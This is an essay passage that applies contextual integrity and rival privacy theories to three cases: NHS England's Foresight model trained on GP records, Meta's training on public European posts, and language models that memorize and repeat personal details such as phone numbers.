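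It also closed the route by which Foresight had got its data. medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint by a campaign group for medical confidentiality, traces that route through published minutes. Foresight was one project in a larger programme on Covid-19 and heart disease that began in 2020. The charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK) ran the programme and approved new projects through its own board. When NHS England sent the pending projects to its independent advisory group in June 2025, the group declined to support most of them.

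Foresight has not restarted, and according to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the team has still not submitted it for approval. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* quotes a preprint that the researchers published in August 2026. They had trained several versions of the model and measured how well it predicted, but had not asked to take any results out of the secure environment when the project was paused. medConfidential also says the Information Commissioner accepted that Foresight was a Covid project but found that it had not followed NHS England's rules. The regulator's report does not seem to be public, so the only source for these findings is medConfidential, which opposes the project.

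### What the model learns and what the records still reveal

Foresight learns much as a text model does, but from medical events instead of words. *Large Language Models for Medical Forecasting* (2024) describes how an earlier version was trained. The researchers extracted diseases, drugs, procedures and symptoms from health records, put each patient's events in date order, and trained a model to predict the next event. The national version started with records that were already coded, though the team hopes to add doctors' notes, blood tests and scans.

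A patient's timeline might list type 2 diabetes, metformin, high blood pressure and chest pain, in that order. The model gives every type of event a probability of coming next. To look further ahead, it adds a predicted event to the timeline and predicts again. If it gives a hospital admission a probability of 0.2, and a heart attack after that admission a probability of 0.1, the probability of that sequence is 0.02. A researcher can generate many such futures for one patient and count how many include a heart attack. *Foresight* (2022), the paper on the original model, points out that the process could in theory continue until the patient's death.

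The British Heart Foundation's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* overstates the protection when it describes the data as records "from which personal information has been stripped away". De-identification replaced the name, address, date of birth and NHS number with a pseudonym, a code that stays the same across all of one person's records. The medical events and their dates remained, because training the model requires them. medConfidential gives the example of a woman who has had three births. The combination of dates is almost certainly unique, so anyone who knew her children's birthdays could find her records and use the pseudonym to find every other diagnosis she has had. The regulator's guidance treats such data as personal data.

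Someone would have to get into the secure environment to find her, though, and it admits only approved researchers. The trained model is a further risk, because it may have memorized some patients' histories. ZME Science reports that Luc Rocher, a privacy researcher at Oxford, called building such models without exposing patients "an open, unsolved scientific problem" and wanted them kept under strict NHS control. The Foresight team kept the model inside the secure environment, so restricted access protected patients more than removing their names did.

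### Whether a purpose is a condition on the flow

Reusing the records to train a model changed very little in contextual integrity's terms. The subjects were patients, the sender was NHS England, the recipients were approved university researchers, and the information was a coded medical history under a pseudonym. All four would have been the same for a study of Covid deaths in the same programme.

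One difference is that NHS England had promised to consult the doctors' bodies about each request, and such a promise is clearly a transmission principle. The BMA said it had not known about Foresight, and medConfidential found no discussion of the project in the advisory groups' minutes from before its launch. In its case study, NHS England mentions "rigorous approval processes" involving members of the public, but these are not the consultation it had promised. On this evidence, Foresight departed from an entrenched norm, regardless of its purpose.

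The doctors also objected to the purpose itself, and it is less clear whether contextual integrity can account for this objection. One view is that a purpose is another transmission principle. Doctors released the records for work on Covid-19, and that condition still bound the recipients after the records arrived. A neighbour who borrows a key to water the plants and then throws a party has broken the terms of the loan, even without passing the key to anyone else.

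English practice supports the view that purpose is part of a data flow, not just a detail of what happens after it. In February 2026 the health secretary had to issue new legal directions to open the same GP data to research on other diseases, even though NHS England already held the data. NHS England told the public that this was "a new purpose", not a new data collection.

Other researchers treat purpose as separate from the transmission principle. *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) summarises a planned survey of college athletes that will vary both. In another project from the same meeting, researchers interviewed nineteen high school students, most of whom judged the sharing of school data more by its purpose than by the type of information. One reason to separate the two is that confidentiality restricts where information goes next, but a person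 can use information for a forbidden purpose without sharing it with anyone.

On a strict reading, a theory of information flow doesn't cover someone who misuses data he is allowed to see but passes none of it on. Suppose an analyst may read prescription records to spot drug shortages, but he also uses them to work out which of his colleagues take antidepressants, and tells no one. A theory of privacy should count this as wrong, which is probably why Nissenbaum was drawn to adding a parameter for use. Treating purpose as a transmission principle solves the problem only where someone set a purpose when passing the data on. NHS England did so for Foresight, so the extra parameter isn't needed there, but it is needed for the patient who posted about her seizures on an open forum without setting a purpose.

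It is still unclear whether Foresight went beyond Covid-19. HDR UK's *CCU078*, the project's entry in a public register, describes a model of patients' histories "across the COVID-19 pandemic". According to the entry, earlier pandemic models had answered single questions, such as the risk of death after admission. The team's slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), include a note that the data was available only for Covid-related research. medConfidential alleges that the team added the note after the scandal broke, but Digital Health's *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* (2025) reported the restriction on 8 May, at the launch. However, the publicity described predicting heart attacks and new diagnoses in general, and NHS England's case study lists uses beyond Covid-19 among the team's aims.

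Both descriptions can be accurate. A model trained to predict heart attacks after Covid has to learn about heart attacks, so it can also predict them in people who never caught Covid. A limit on purpose therefore has to cover how people use the finished model as well as why it was trained. The researchers' published evaluation concerned direct and indirect outcomes of Covid-19. If they used the model for nothing else, they may have stayed narrowly within the purpose, but using it to plan liver clinics would have fallen outside it.

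### Whether better care could justify the departure

The second half of the procedure allows a good enough reason to defeat the presumption against Foresight, and the researchers have a serious one. Predicting illness early could let doctors prevent some of it, and smaller datasets often contain too few people with rare diseases or from minority groups to predict anything about them. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) states the technical argument in its title. King's College London says an earlier version of Foresight had already shown promise in a trial at two NHS trusts. Asking 57 million people individually for consent would take years and probably miss many of the patients already missing from existing data.

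Ordinary approval is slow too. *ReLEAF* (2026), a proposal for faster access, cites waits of 8 to 15 months at three British providers of health data, and notes that researchers find it hard to specify an analysis before they have seen the data. Cathie Sudlow, who oversaw Foresight's approval at HDR UK, told a parliamentary committee that several improvements in data access made during the pandemic had since been withdrawn. She argued that similar access could do even more good against heart disease, cancer and dementia. The health service also fails a patient who dies of a heart attack that nobody predicted, and using records in a secure environment exposes other patients to little risk.

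The doctors argue that the records are valuable because patients tell a GP things they would tell nobody else, expecting the GP to use them for their care. NHS England obtained a copy of those records in an emergency by promising to limit their use, and if it stretches that limit afterwards, doctors and patients have less reason to cooperate in the next emergency. This is a practical worry, since a 2021 plan to collect GP data for research in general collapsed within weeks of its launch. David Wrigley of the BMA told Pulse that patients should not have to worry about their words being fed to AI models without full safeguards. Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the RCGP, accepted that AI could improve care and lighten GPs' workload, but warned that a loss of trust would undermine it. If patients withhold information, the records and any model trained on them get worse.

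These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the benefits come from training on the data, while most of the damage to trust comes from skipping the promised consultation. The researchers could have applied for review and accepted a delay of some months. So even if better care would justify training Foresight, it hardly justifies skipping the review. The benefits are also still forecasts, since no result has left the secure environment. The arguments truly conflict only if reviewers would have refused, as they did with most of the neighbouring projects, and in that case the researchers needed to argue openly for a wider purpose.

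Philosophers can also disagree about whether a justified flow of data still involves a loss of privacy. Nissenbaum holds that a flow that passes the evaluation does not violate privacy. At the symposium, Sophia Wushanley argued that privacy often works as a barrier to sharing, and that other values sometimes outweigh its loss. On her view, privacy is still lost in those cases. This fits the case of a patient who would have refused, because the patient may be owed notice or a way to opt out even if the model saves lives.

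The procedure explains how to evaluate a practice but does not specify who should do it. At present each GP practice is the data controller for its own records, so it decides how they are shared and is legally responsible for them. In *Data sovereignty and stewardship*, Ali (2026), a trainee GP, discusses a proposed shift of that control from clinicians to politicians. The health minister Zubir Ahmed told Parliament in March 2026 that the government would move towards national and regional decisions on research access, according to Parallel Parliament's *General Practitioners* (2026). Unlike GPs, ministers are accountable to voters, but GPs have to face the patient afterwards. HDR UK was in the weakest position to decide, because it was approving projects in a programme it ran.

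The 2026 directions are a better model for changing a norm. Studies may now use the GP data for research beyond Covid-19 if the participants have explicitly consented, or if the law on people who lack capacity allows it (Gray, 2026, *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*). A group that included the BMA, the RCGP and the National Data Guardian reviewed the first three applicants' consent arrangements and was satisfied. Foresight could not use this route without losing most of the 57 million people in its dataset.

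### What patients could refuse

Nobody asked those people individually, so Foresight fails the consent test. They did have some ways to refuse. A patient can register a Type 1 objection with her GP practice, and NHS England agreed to respect these objections when collecting the GP data. ZME Science notes that they do not cover hospital visits, vaccination records or national registries. Nobody can remove one person's record from a trained model. A second scheme, the national data opt-out, generally does not apply to Covid-19 work. medConfidential accepts that exception for the pandemic, but argues that it lapses if Foresight was not really a pandemic project. Whether the national opt-out should have applied therefore depends on the same dispute about purpose. Under either scheme, failing to opt out is doubtful evidence of agreement from anyone who has never heard of it.

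Here too, the consent test is too broad. It would count the ordinary Covid studies as wrongs, because nobody asked patients about those either, yet the doctors' bodies supported them. The doctors' bodies objected to this use of the data in particular, which the consent test cannot distinguish from the others.

The harm test is hard to apply here because no victim has been identified. Nobody has shown that an outsider recognised a patient, no doctor has acted on a prediction, and removing one person's timeline would barely change the model. If Foresight would have prevented deaths, the test might even count against the pause, though those patients could not be identified either. The most plausible harm is that someone loses trust and keeps a symptom to herself, and the team may not have used her records.

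Contextual integrity captures the doctors' objection, but whether training Foresight wronged the patients depends on which norm it broke. The duty to consult was owed first to the bodies representing doctors, and patients can complain of its breach only indirectly, because their doctors were meant to be looking out for them. The rule limiting use of the records to Covid-19 purposes protects what patients said in confidence, and an individual patient can waive it by consenting to a wider study, as the 2026 directions allow. If the team went beyond that limit, it wronged the patients directly, including those who will never find out.

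Many medical datasets have no limit as clear as this one. At the 2026 symposium, Jiunn-Tyng Yeh, Margot Hanley and Yan Shvartzshnaider applied contextual integrity to a sleep foundation model, a general model that combines readings from several sensors and can be adapted to many tasks. Developers of such models often pool data that people gave in different settings, for different purposes and under different forms of consent. The model's later uses may be unknown when a clinic records a patient's sleep. If nobody can yet say what a later use will be, its purpose cannot serve as a transmission principle and the patient cannot validly agree to it.

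Asking for agreement to "research" avoids the difficulty, but only because it permits almost anything. The alternative is to decide again for each new use. That is possible while one institution controls the model, as NHS England does with Foresight, but very hard once copies circulate. Researchers do not seem to plan for this. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider also summarise a study of 52 research proposals at Stanford, only 19 of which discussed privacy explicitly. The study identified 23 information flows in the proposals, 17 of which crossed from one context into another, often through later reuse.

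The analysts of the sleep model were worried about its use in insurance. A patient may agree to every recording and diagnosis, and an insurer may still price her policy on a risk that the model predicted from her breathing. That prediction did not exist when she agreed to the recordings. In a survey of 598 people, also presented at the symposium, respondents found it less acceptable to pass on AI outputs about someone's distant future than outputs about the present or near future. The insurer's prediction may be about the distant future, and medical confidentiality should cover it for the same reason that it covers heart disease inferred from step counts.

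## Public posts used by Meta to train its models

Like NHS England, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, already held the data it wanted to use, but no doctors' committee had restricted that data to one purpose. In June 2024 the company notified European users that it would train generative models on their posts, photographs and captions, and on the messages they sent to its AI. It did not ask for consent, but it offered a form for objecting. Gómez Ortega, Morales Ornelas and Genç (2025) report in *Surrendering to Powerlesness* that the form required users to explain how the processing affected them. Meta told several artists who completed the form that it could not act until they proved that its AI's answers contained their personal information. Meta paused the plan after regulators raised concerns.

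Meta tried again in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the new plan covered the public posts and comments of adult users in the EU's 27 countries, as well as questions people put to Meta AI. Users could object before training began on 27 May, and the objection form no longer required an explanation. According to the law firm Freshfields (2025), Meta had spent the intervening year working with the Irish Data Protection Commission and had added technical measures to de-identify the data.

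heise online's *Urgent decision* reports that a consumer association in North Rhine-Westphalia applied for an injunction against Meta on 12 May. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne rejected the application on 23 May. According to Digital Policy Alert, the court found that Meta had a legitimate purpose and needed large volumes of data, and that its interests outweighed those of users once the safeguards were taken into account. These were summary proceedings, so the court made only a preliminary assessment of the law. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, the decision extends to health information that users share on the platforms, and Germany's federal data protection commissioner called it "unbelievable".

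*If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026) reported in October that people in the EU and the UK can still object. The option does not appear for users in the United States. That month, Meta published new terms for business accounts that would have let it train on websites connected to those accounts. After protests, it moved the start date from 30 October to 20 November, deleted the word "train" and limited the uses to advertising and business products. Cole notes that the new wording still gives Meta plenty of leeway.

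### Legitimate interests and reasonable expectations

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, allows a company to use personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest in doing so. The company must need the data for that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, explained in Opinion 28/2024 how these conditions apply to AI models.

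The balance depends partly on what people can reasonably expect. The Board told regulators to consider whether the data was public, what relationship the person had with the company, in what context the company got the data, and whether people knew it was online. A company does not create a reasonable expectation merely by mentioning AI training in its privacy policy. The Board also listed safeguards that can tip the balance towards the company, such as an unconditional right to opt out before training starts.

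This part of European law comes closest to contextual integrity because it takes the original setting into account. But people's expectations are only one factor, so training can be lawful even when it goes against them. *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data*, a commentary that defends the company, accepts that expectations matter but warns against giving them too much weight for old posts. It also argues that if Meta's opt-out was not enough, nobody could train a model in the EU. That may be a reason to let Meta go ahead, but it is irrelevant to what people expected when they wrote the posts.

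The law may soon favour developers more clearly. On 21 October 2026 the EU's member states agreed their negotiating position on a package of amendments (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). A new Article 88bis would let developers rely on legitimate interest to build and run AI systems (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Many already do, but lawyers dispute whether they may. The campaign group noyb, which had complained about Meta's original plan, says in *AI* (2026) that the article would make such processing automatically lawful, even for data that people entered decades ago. The text mentions the right to object, but noyb points out that this right already exists. The article is not yet law, and Cornelißen expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027.

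### Whether silence is consent

A company that offers only an objection form treats silence as permission. To pass the consent test, that silence must meet the same conditions as any other agreement.

Gómez Ortega and colleagues interviewed 20 Instagram users from Latin America, half of them living in the EU, and went through each participant's own posts with them. Sixteen had known nothing about how Meta processed personal data. The ten in the EU should all have received the 2024 notification of Meta's plan, but only three were even vaguely aware of the change, and they had heard about it in the news. The sample is too small to show how many Europeans missed the notices, and Meta sent new ones in 2025. But if people don't know about the plan, their failure to object isn't evidence of what they want.

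Refusing was also harder for some users than for others. One participant compared Meta to a flimsy boat in a storm, which people board because they would otherwise drown. That comparison applies to leaving Instagram, but Europeans could object without leaving. The objection form was not available in Latin America, where users resorted to posting images declaring that they did not consent.

Other people's posts are a bigger problem for consent. Meta warned in its 2024 form that even after a successful objection, it might still use information about someone who appeared in another user's photograph or caption. The same applied to people with no account. One participant, looking at a picture of herself with her mother and grandparents, said that her own agreement would not settle the matter because nobody was asking them. She was right, because if each person has a claim to decide about her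 own likeness, one user cannot waive it for everyone else in the picture.

Nissenbaum's objection to notice and consent, that people cannot understand every relevant fact when they agree, applies strongly to generative models. Participants in the interviews could roughly picture how browsing for shoes leads to advertisements for shoes, but not how a swimsuit photograph would affect an AI model or where it might resurface. Clearer drafting would not help much, because a notice that covered every later use would be too long to read, and a short one would omit the details that people care about. Some of those details are not yet settled, since Meta itself cannot list every product it will build on the model. Nissenbaum therefore wants substantive norms for each context to limit what companies may do, regardless of whether people consent.

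A defender of consent can reply that nobody ever knows all the relevant facts. A patient can validly agree to an operation without knowing how the anaesthetic works, as long as she understands the main risks and what the surgeon plans to do. Meta could tell users in two sentences that it wants to train a system on their public posts, that the system might occasionally repeat something from them, and that it cannot fully remove a post afterwards. Most adults would understand that well enough to say yes or no.

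Asking would also have been feasible. In Arab News' *Meta faces row over plan to use European data for AI*, noyb's founder Max Schrems says that Meta could ask its roughly 400 million European users, and that agreement from 10%, or about 40 million people, would be enough to train on. Meta could have tried this, though those who agreed might differ from those who didn't, and the model might end up worse at some smaller languages. Even with opt-in, as the commentary defending Meta points out, people can withdraw consent after training, when the company can't extract their posts from the model, just as it can't after a late objection.

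Constant requests for consent would wear people out, but researchers can ask less often. *Contextual Consent* (2017), on the use of social media in health research, describes a method by the computer scientists Hutton and Henderson in which software infers the norms of a context and researchers ask again only when a use departs from them. Training a chatbot on holiday pictures would surely require a new request. But the method needs an account of the norms, so a consent test of this kind depends on something like contextual integrity to determine when to ask.

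### A post from ten years ago

Suppose that in 2015 a man posted a photograph of a dinner on his public Facebook page, with a caption congratulating his friend Marta on a year without a seizure. About forty acquaintances usually saw his posts, and he wrote this one for them. In 2025 Meta trained a model on it. The subjects and the type of information stayed the same. Meta already had the post, so the change was mainly in how it was used, though the model's users might now receive something derived from it. The transmission principle had been sharing among acquaintances, and it became use for product development unless the poster objected.

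In 2015 there were no norms about generative models, but more general norms applied to posts like this one. Acquaintances could reply to the post or mention it to a mutual friend. If one of them had collected such captions and sold them to a greeting-card company, most people would have disapproved. Facebook did use posts to choose advertisements, so users could expect some commercial use. But showing the man an advertisement does not put Marta's epilepsy into a product for strangers. Meta's training therefore seems to depart from an entrenched norm.

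The public setting weakens the man's complaint, because he could have limited the post to friends, but not Marta's, because she never chose the setting. Participants in Gómez Ortega and colleagues' study made a similar distinction. They accepted training on landscapes, food, stock phrases and posts about their work that they had meant for a wide audience. They always rejected it for posts that showed other people, and more strongly if those people were children, had died or avoided social media. They also objected more to the use of older posts. One participant found it strange that Instagram would "come back" to pictures from long ago, some of which showed her and others as teenagers.

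The evaluation does not justify using the caption about Marta. Several participants thought that more varied data might improve the models, but one caption adds almost nothing, and Meta could leave out posts that identify anyone besides the poster. The damage to friendship is probably small too, because most participants expected to keep using Instagram. But the norm protects a claim of Marta's, which she could waive by telling her friend to share her news with anyone he liked. Meta therefore wrongs Marta more clearly than it wrongs the friend who wrote the post. Under the consent test, Meta also wrongs her, and perhaps him if he never saw the notice. Under the harm test, training alone wrongs neither of them, unless unease at finding out counts as harm.

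### What a survey of chatbot users can show

The closest large experiment on what people expect concerns conversations with chatbots. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 adults in the United States who used ChatGPT. Each read 30 short scenarios in which someone shares the participant's ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied seven features: the recipient, the recipient's location, the purpose, the subject matter, whether the user had been asked or informed, whether the conversations were anonymised, and whether identifying details had been removed. Participants rated how appropriate each use was and how much it would concern them, giving 9,000 ratings of each kind.

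On average they rated appropriateness at 37.6 out of 100 and concern at 67.3. Only the safeguards made a detectable difference.

| Change to the vignette | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| User not informed, instead of asked for consent in advance | −4.15 | +2.42 |
| User informed, instead of asked in advance | −0.37 (not significant) | +0.23 (not significant) |
| Identifying details left in | −2.03 | +2.33 |
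| Conversations not anonymised | −1.36 | +1.12 (not significant) |

These effects are small, at most about 0.13 of a standard deviation. The published p-value for anonymisation, below 0.001, looks wrong, since the estimate and its standard error imply about 0.02. Even with every safeguard in place, the model's baseline rating for appropriateness was 41.4, below the neutral midpoint. It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a hospital or an insurance company, or whether the purpose was training AI models or improving the user's experience.

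Tran and colleagues take the results as support for contextual integrity, because safeguards are transmission principles. But the theory also predicts that recipients and purposes matter, and in this study they did not. Participants may have disliked all sharing of their chats so much that little else affected their answers. The results don't clearly favour the consent test either. Participants judged asking the user hardly better than informing them, though the vignettes left out whether the user had agreed.

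The study can't establish what people think about Meta's use of posts. Participants considered chatbot conversations more sensitive than social media posts, and 82% called the conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Chats are private, whereas public posts already have an audience. The participants were also American, and the vignettes described passing data to someone new. The study does suggest that telling people about a use matters but doesn't make the use acceptable. A similar experiment with old posts, varying their age and whether they show other people, would be more useful.

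### Changing a norm by breaking it

Even a perfect survey would leave another problem. If Meta goes on training on posts for another ten years, people may stop minding, and the training would then seem acceptable under a theory that starts from entrenched norms. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), Diamantis raises a similar worry about courts. He argues that if neutral judges sincerely applied the theory to disputes between individuals and companies that collect data, their rulings would increasingly favor the companies.

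Part of the trouble is the evaluation, in which judges would have to weigh autonomy, democracy, security, efficiency, the pursuit of wealth and other values. None of these has a settled meaning, and the theory does not rank them. Under a consent test, a firm that hides a practice from its customers has plainly violated their privacy. Diamantis suspects that contextual integrity has no such plain cases, because nearly every use of data serves some value on the list. He quotes the legal scholar Michael Birnhack, who argued in 2011 that the procedure looks neutral but requires moral judgements at many stages, so the result depends on who applies it. He also quotes the sociologist James Rule, who wrote in 2019 that conscientious analysts with the same facts would not necessarily agree, since people still dispute what justice and democracy mean.

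The context is also open to dispute. Nissenbaum treats friends on Facebook as friends in the ordinary sense, but people also sell furniture and organise campaigns there, and Meta could describe its users as customers of an advertising business. Each description is partly true and brings different norms, and Diamantis finds nothing in the theory that gives a neutral judge a reason to prefer the users' version. In such a dispute, a company can hire the experts, make the same argument in every court, and design the platform itself.

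Judges' mistakes would then accumulate in companies' favor. A company can slightly alter a practice that a court wrongly forbids and try again, but an individual cannot easily reopen the question after a court wrongly permits one, and people's expectations adjust to what companies are now allowed to do. Companies can also change their practices in steps too small for anyone to sue over. Nissenbaum admitted in her 2010 book that the framework seems to offer no buffer against such shifts, and hoped that the norms of established contexts would be strong enough to stop them.

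Meta's record partly fits this prediction. Regulators held up the plan in 2024, the company returned a year later with a revised version, a court let it proceed, and governments now want to put its legal basis into statute. But the revised version had better safeguards, and the protests of October 2026 made Meta partly back down. Legislators can also repeal a rule that requires consent, so a persistent company could overcome a fixed rule too. Diamantis does not claim that any rival theory would do better. He predicts the danger from how litigation usually works, and no series of court decisions has yet tested that prediction.

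Other critics worry that the theory protects old norms too well. The philosopher Elizabeth O'Neill proposed in 2022 to extend contextual integrity from information to technological change in general. An evaluator would ask whether a technology disrupts entrenched norms, whether those norms serve people's shared ends, and whether the disruption is a problem overall. She advised caution about removing a norm before understanding why it exists. Van de Poel replied in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change* (2022) that some norms survive because they suit the powerful, a point Nissenbaum concedes. A technology can also deepen an imbalance of power without breaking any norm, and an evaluator following O'Neill's procedure would then miss it. He thinks social media in particular blur friendship, work and public debate, so that people no longer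 know which norms apply and may need new ones. O'Neill can answer that shared ends ultimately decide the matter, but van de Poel finds that notion too broad to be much help, since people's ends can be mistaken.

Both worries arise from starting with the norms people currently follow, since an analyst then inherits bad old norms as well as bad new ones. At the symposium that Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider report on, the computer scientist Noah Apthorpe described "context gaming", in which organisations shape what users expect, for instance through manipulative design, so that a questionable flow looks acceptable. He proposed using contextual integrity alongside data minimisation, the GDPR principle that a company may process only the data its purpose requires. A company cannot meet this standard by getting people used to its practices, because that doesn't change how much data a model needs.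 But it can define its purpose broadly. The Cologne court accepted that Meta needed large volumes of data, while Schrems thought data from a tenth of the users would be enough.

### What makes a norm legitimate

Defenders of contextual integrity reply that only legitimate norms count. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) notes that a privacy norm may describe what people usually do, prescribe what they ought to do, or both, and that it may be legitimate or illegitimate. If Meta wears down resistance to its use of public posts, it changes what people usually do but not what anyone ought to do. This reply works only if legitimate norms can be identified without appealing to privacy. Otherwise the theory is circular, because it defines privacy as the flow of information under legitimate norms and then identifies those norms by whether they protect privacy.

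One response is to appeal to the purpose of the context. According to *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024), norms support a context's purpose, such as a healthy population, by balancing the goals of the people in it, such as doctors, patients and insurers. This account is not circular, because health can be defined without the concept of privacy. It works well for medicine but is harder to apply to Facebook, where people dispute whether the context is friendship, commerce or both.

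Another test is how a norm arose. An analyst could disregard a change in expectations if a company caused it through the practice being assessed and people had no realistic way to refuse that practice. Similarly, a landlord who enters his tenants' flats without notice until they stop complaining has not gained permission to enter. This test isn't circular either, because it depends on what caused the change and whether people had alternatives. It is also less sweeping than a ban on all norms that companies started. Many users protested when Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006, but later came to rely on it. Their acceptance could count if they found the feature useful and could have done without it.

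It is hard to tell acceptance from resignation. In interviews presented at the same symposium, high school students were mostly comfortable with the software their schools used, but they had no choice about using it, so their comfort might have been mere compliance. But in the survey of 598 people about AI outputs, those who felt most resigned about their data tended to rate the sharing of AI outputs as less appropriate, which suggests that people can give up resisting a practice without coming to approve of it. Asking people what they consider right, and not only what they expect, might reveal the difference.

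Both tests draw on the rival theories, since the purpose of a context depends partly on people's interests and the history test depends on whether they could refuse a norm. But they need only have been able to refuse the norm as a whole, so the history test doesn't require every user to agree to every use. It also suggests that the norms in force when a post was written should govern it, unless the people it concerns have since had a real chance to reject the new ones. Meta's notices therefore cannot change the terms of a caption from 2015. They do more to justify using the posts of someone who read them, could have objected and kept posting in 2026, but they still don't justify that use to a friend who appears in the picture.

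## Personal details that a model repeats from its training data

Meta's models will probably never repeat the caption about Marta, because one post among billions rarely leaves a detectable trace. But models do reproduce some details from their training data. Contextual integrity is easier to apply to these cases than to training itself, because information has clearly passed to someone.

### Why models memorize

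Training rewards memorization because a model's error falls whenever it gives the next piece of a document a higher probability. A model that could recite every document would have the lowest error of all, as Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They studied GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages. Its average error on that text was only about 10% lower than on new text. A model with such a small average gap can still memorize some documents, though many researchers took gaps like this to mean that large models memorize almost nothing.

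A phone number is a likely exception. Knowing English helps a model predict an ordinary sentence, but it doesn't help with digits. A model that gives each digit of a ten-digit number a probability of 0.1 has an error of about 2.3 per digit, or 23 for the whole number. Unless the surrounding text hints at the number, the model can reduce that error only by storing the number.

A model is more likely to memorize a personal detail that is repeated in its training data, because every copy pushes the weights in the same direction. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) calls repetition one of the clearest predictors of memorization. Larger models also memorize more. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), a model with seven billion weights memorized up to 50% less code than a larger one trained on the same data.

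Models are especially likely to memorize unusual text, as Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) note in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* But a model has little to store about someone the training data hardly mentions. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, reports that models often group such people together, which limits how well the models can reconstruct details about any one person. The details most at risk are therefore unusual strings that appear many times, such as a phone number at the foot of every message in an archive.

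### What researchers have recovered

Carlini and colleagues selected 1,800 samples of GPT-2's output that looked memorized and confirmed with OpenAI that over 600 matched the training data word for word. Sixteen samples contained contact details of private individuals. One included a man's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number, all correct.

Image models can also reproduce their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) recovered over a hundred near-identical copies of training pictures from Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen, including photographs of identifiable people. For Stable Diffusion, they examined only the 350,000 most duplicated of 160 million training pictures, so the risk to an ordinary family photograph is much lower than even this small number of copies suggests.

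Later that year, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) described tests of ChatGPT and terabytes of output from 17 other models. The researchers confirmed that ChatGPT also reproduced training text, and they searched the web by hand for 500 passages that it might have memorized. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022, later updated) cites this work as showing that ChatGPT could give out the phone numbers of many people who had put them online for some other purpose.

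Most measurements from 2025 and 2026 use small open models, because researchers need the training data to confirm that a detail came from it. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, took 483 real email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers from an open training set and checked whether models released in 2023 would complete each one exactly, given the text before it. The largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, completed 13.6% and the smallest 2.7%. The largest completed nearly a fifth of the email addresses but only about six of the 142 phone numbers.

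Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, doubt that results like these show memorization. The text before an email address often gives the owner's name and employer, which are enough to guess the address. The team tested three models across 32 languages. The largest model completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers, and many of the phone numbers came just after a fax number that differed by a digit or two. When the team excluded cases where the text revealed much of the answer, the success rate fell almost to zero in every language.

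The two studies used different models, so the second does not refute the first. Guessing from a name cannot explain the IP addresses that Subramani and colleagues recovered, though a similar address nearby might. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) notes that a model can also produce a valid-looking email address that never appeared in its training data, which a careless researcher would count as a leak.

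Models seem to repeat whole passages even less often. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) reports that a Portuguese model matched at most six consecutive words in over 99% of samples from its training text. This is less reassuring for personal details than for copied articles, since a name and a phone number fit into six words. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, and stresses that memorization is very uneven. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) found many birthdays, email addresses and home addresses in a widely used training set and confirmed that Meta's Llama 3.2 can leak such details, but these findings do not show how often it does.

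For most people, the risk that a model will repeat a particular detail is probably small, but they cannot easily find out whether they are exceptions. None of these recent studies gives a rate for the leading commercial models.

### A public phone number given to a stranger

GPT-2 reproduced the personal details of a man whom Tramèr and colleagues call Peter W. They say he had put his phone number beside technical documents in a report to the government, while Carlini and colleagues describe it as contact information for a software project. On either account, he published it so that readers could reach him about the work. A stranger might now ask a chatbot for the number.

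| | Old web page | Chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Peter W., as the contact for technical work | Peter W., as a private person |
| Sender | Peter W. | The company that runs the chatbot |
| Recipient | Readers of the documents | Anyone who asks about him |
| Type of information | A phone number | The same number, without the page around it |
| Transmission principle | For questions about the work | On request, for any purpose |

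The sender, the recipient and the transmission principle have changed, and so has the role in which the number identifies him, even though the number is the same and was already public.

Norms about contact details often limit what readers may do with them more than who may read them. A model that repeats such details may therefore break a norm even if its users could already have opened the original page and so aren't really new recipients. Carlini and colleagues found the recovered details fairly easily through ordinary web searches. If someone puts up a poster in the street to sell a piano, any passer-by may read the number and ring about the piano. Someone who collects numbers from posters and hands them to whoever asks breaks the seller's reasonable expectation, even though the street is public.

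A search engine would show the stranger what the number is for, and if Peter deleted the page, the search result would eventually disappear too. A model can keep producing the number, and Brown and colleagues warn that models can preserve text that people have since changed or removed. The difference between a search engine and a model is greatest for old, obscure or deleted pages. If Peter advertised the number on his own homepage for anyone to call, the chatbot's answer would probably be acceptable.

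The norm also protects a claim of Peter's, since he could waive that claim by advertising the number in that way. So if the evaluation does not justify departing from the norm, the company wrongs him. The company may not have known that its model had memorized this number, but developers have known since 2020 that such leaks happen.

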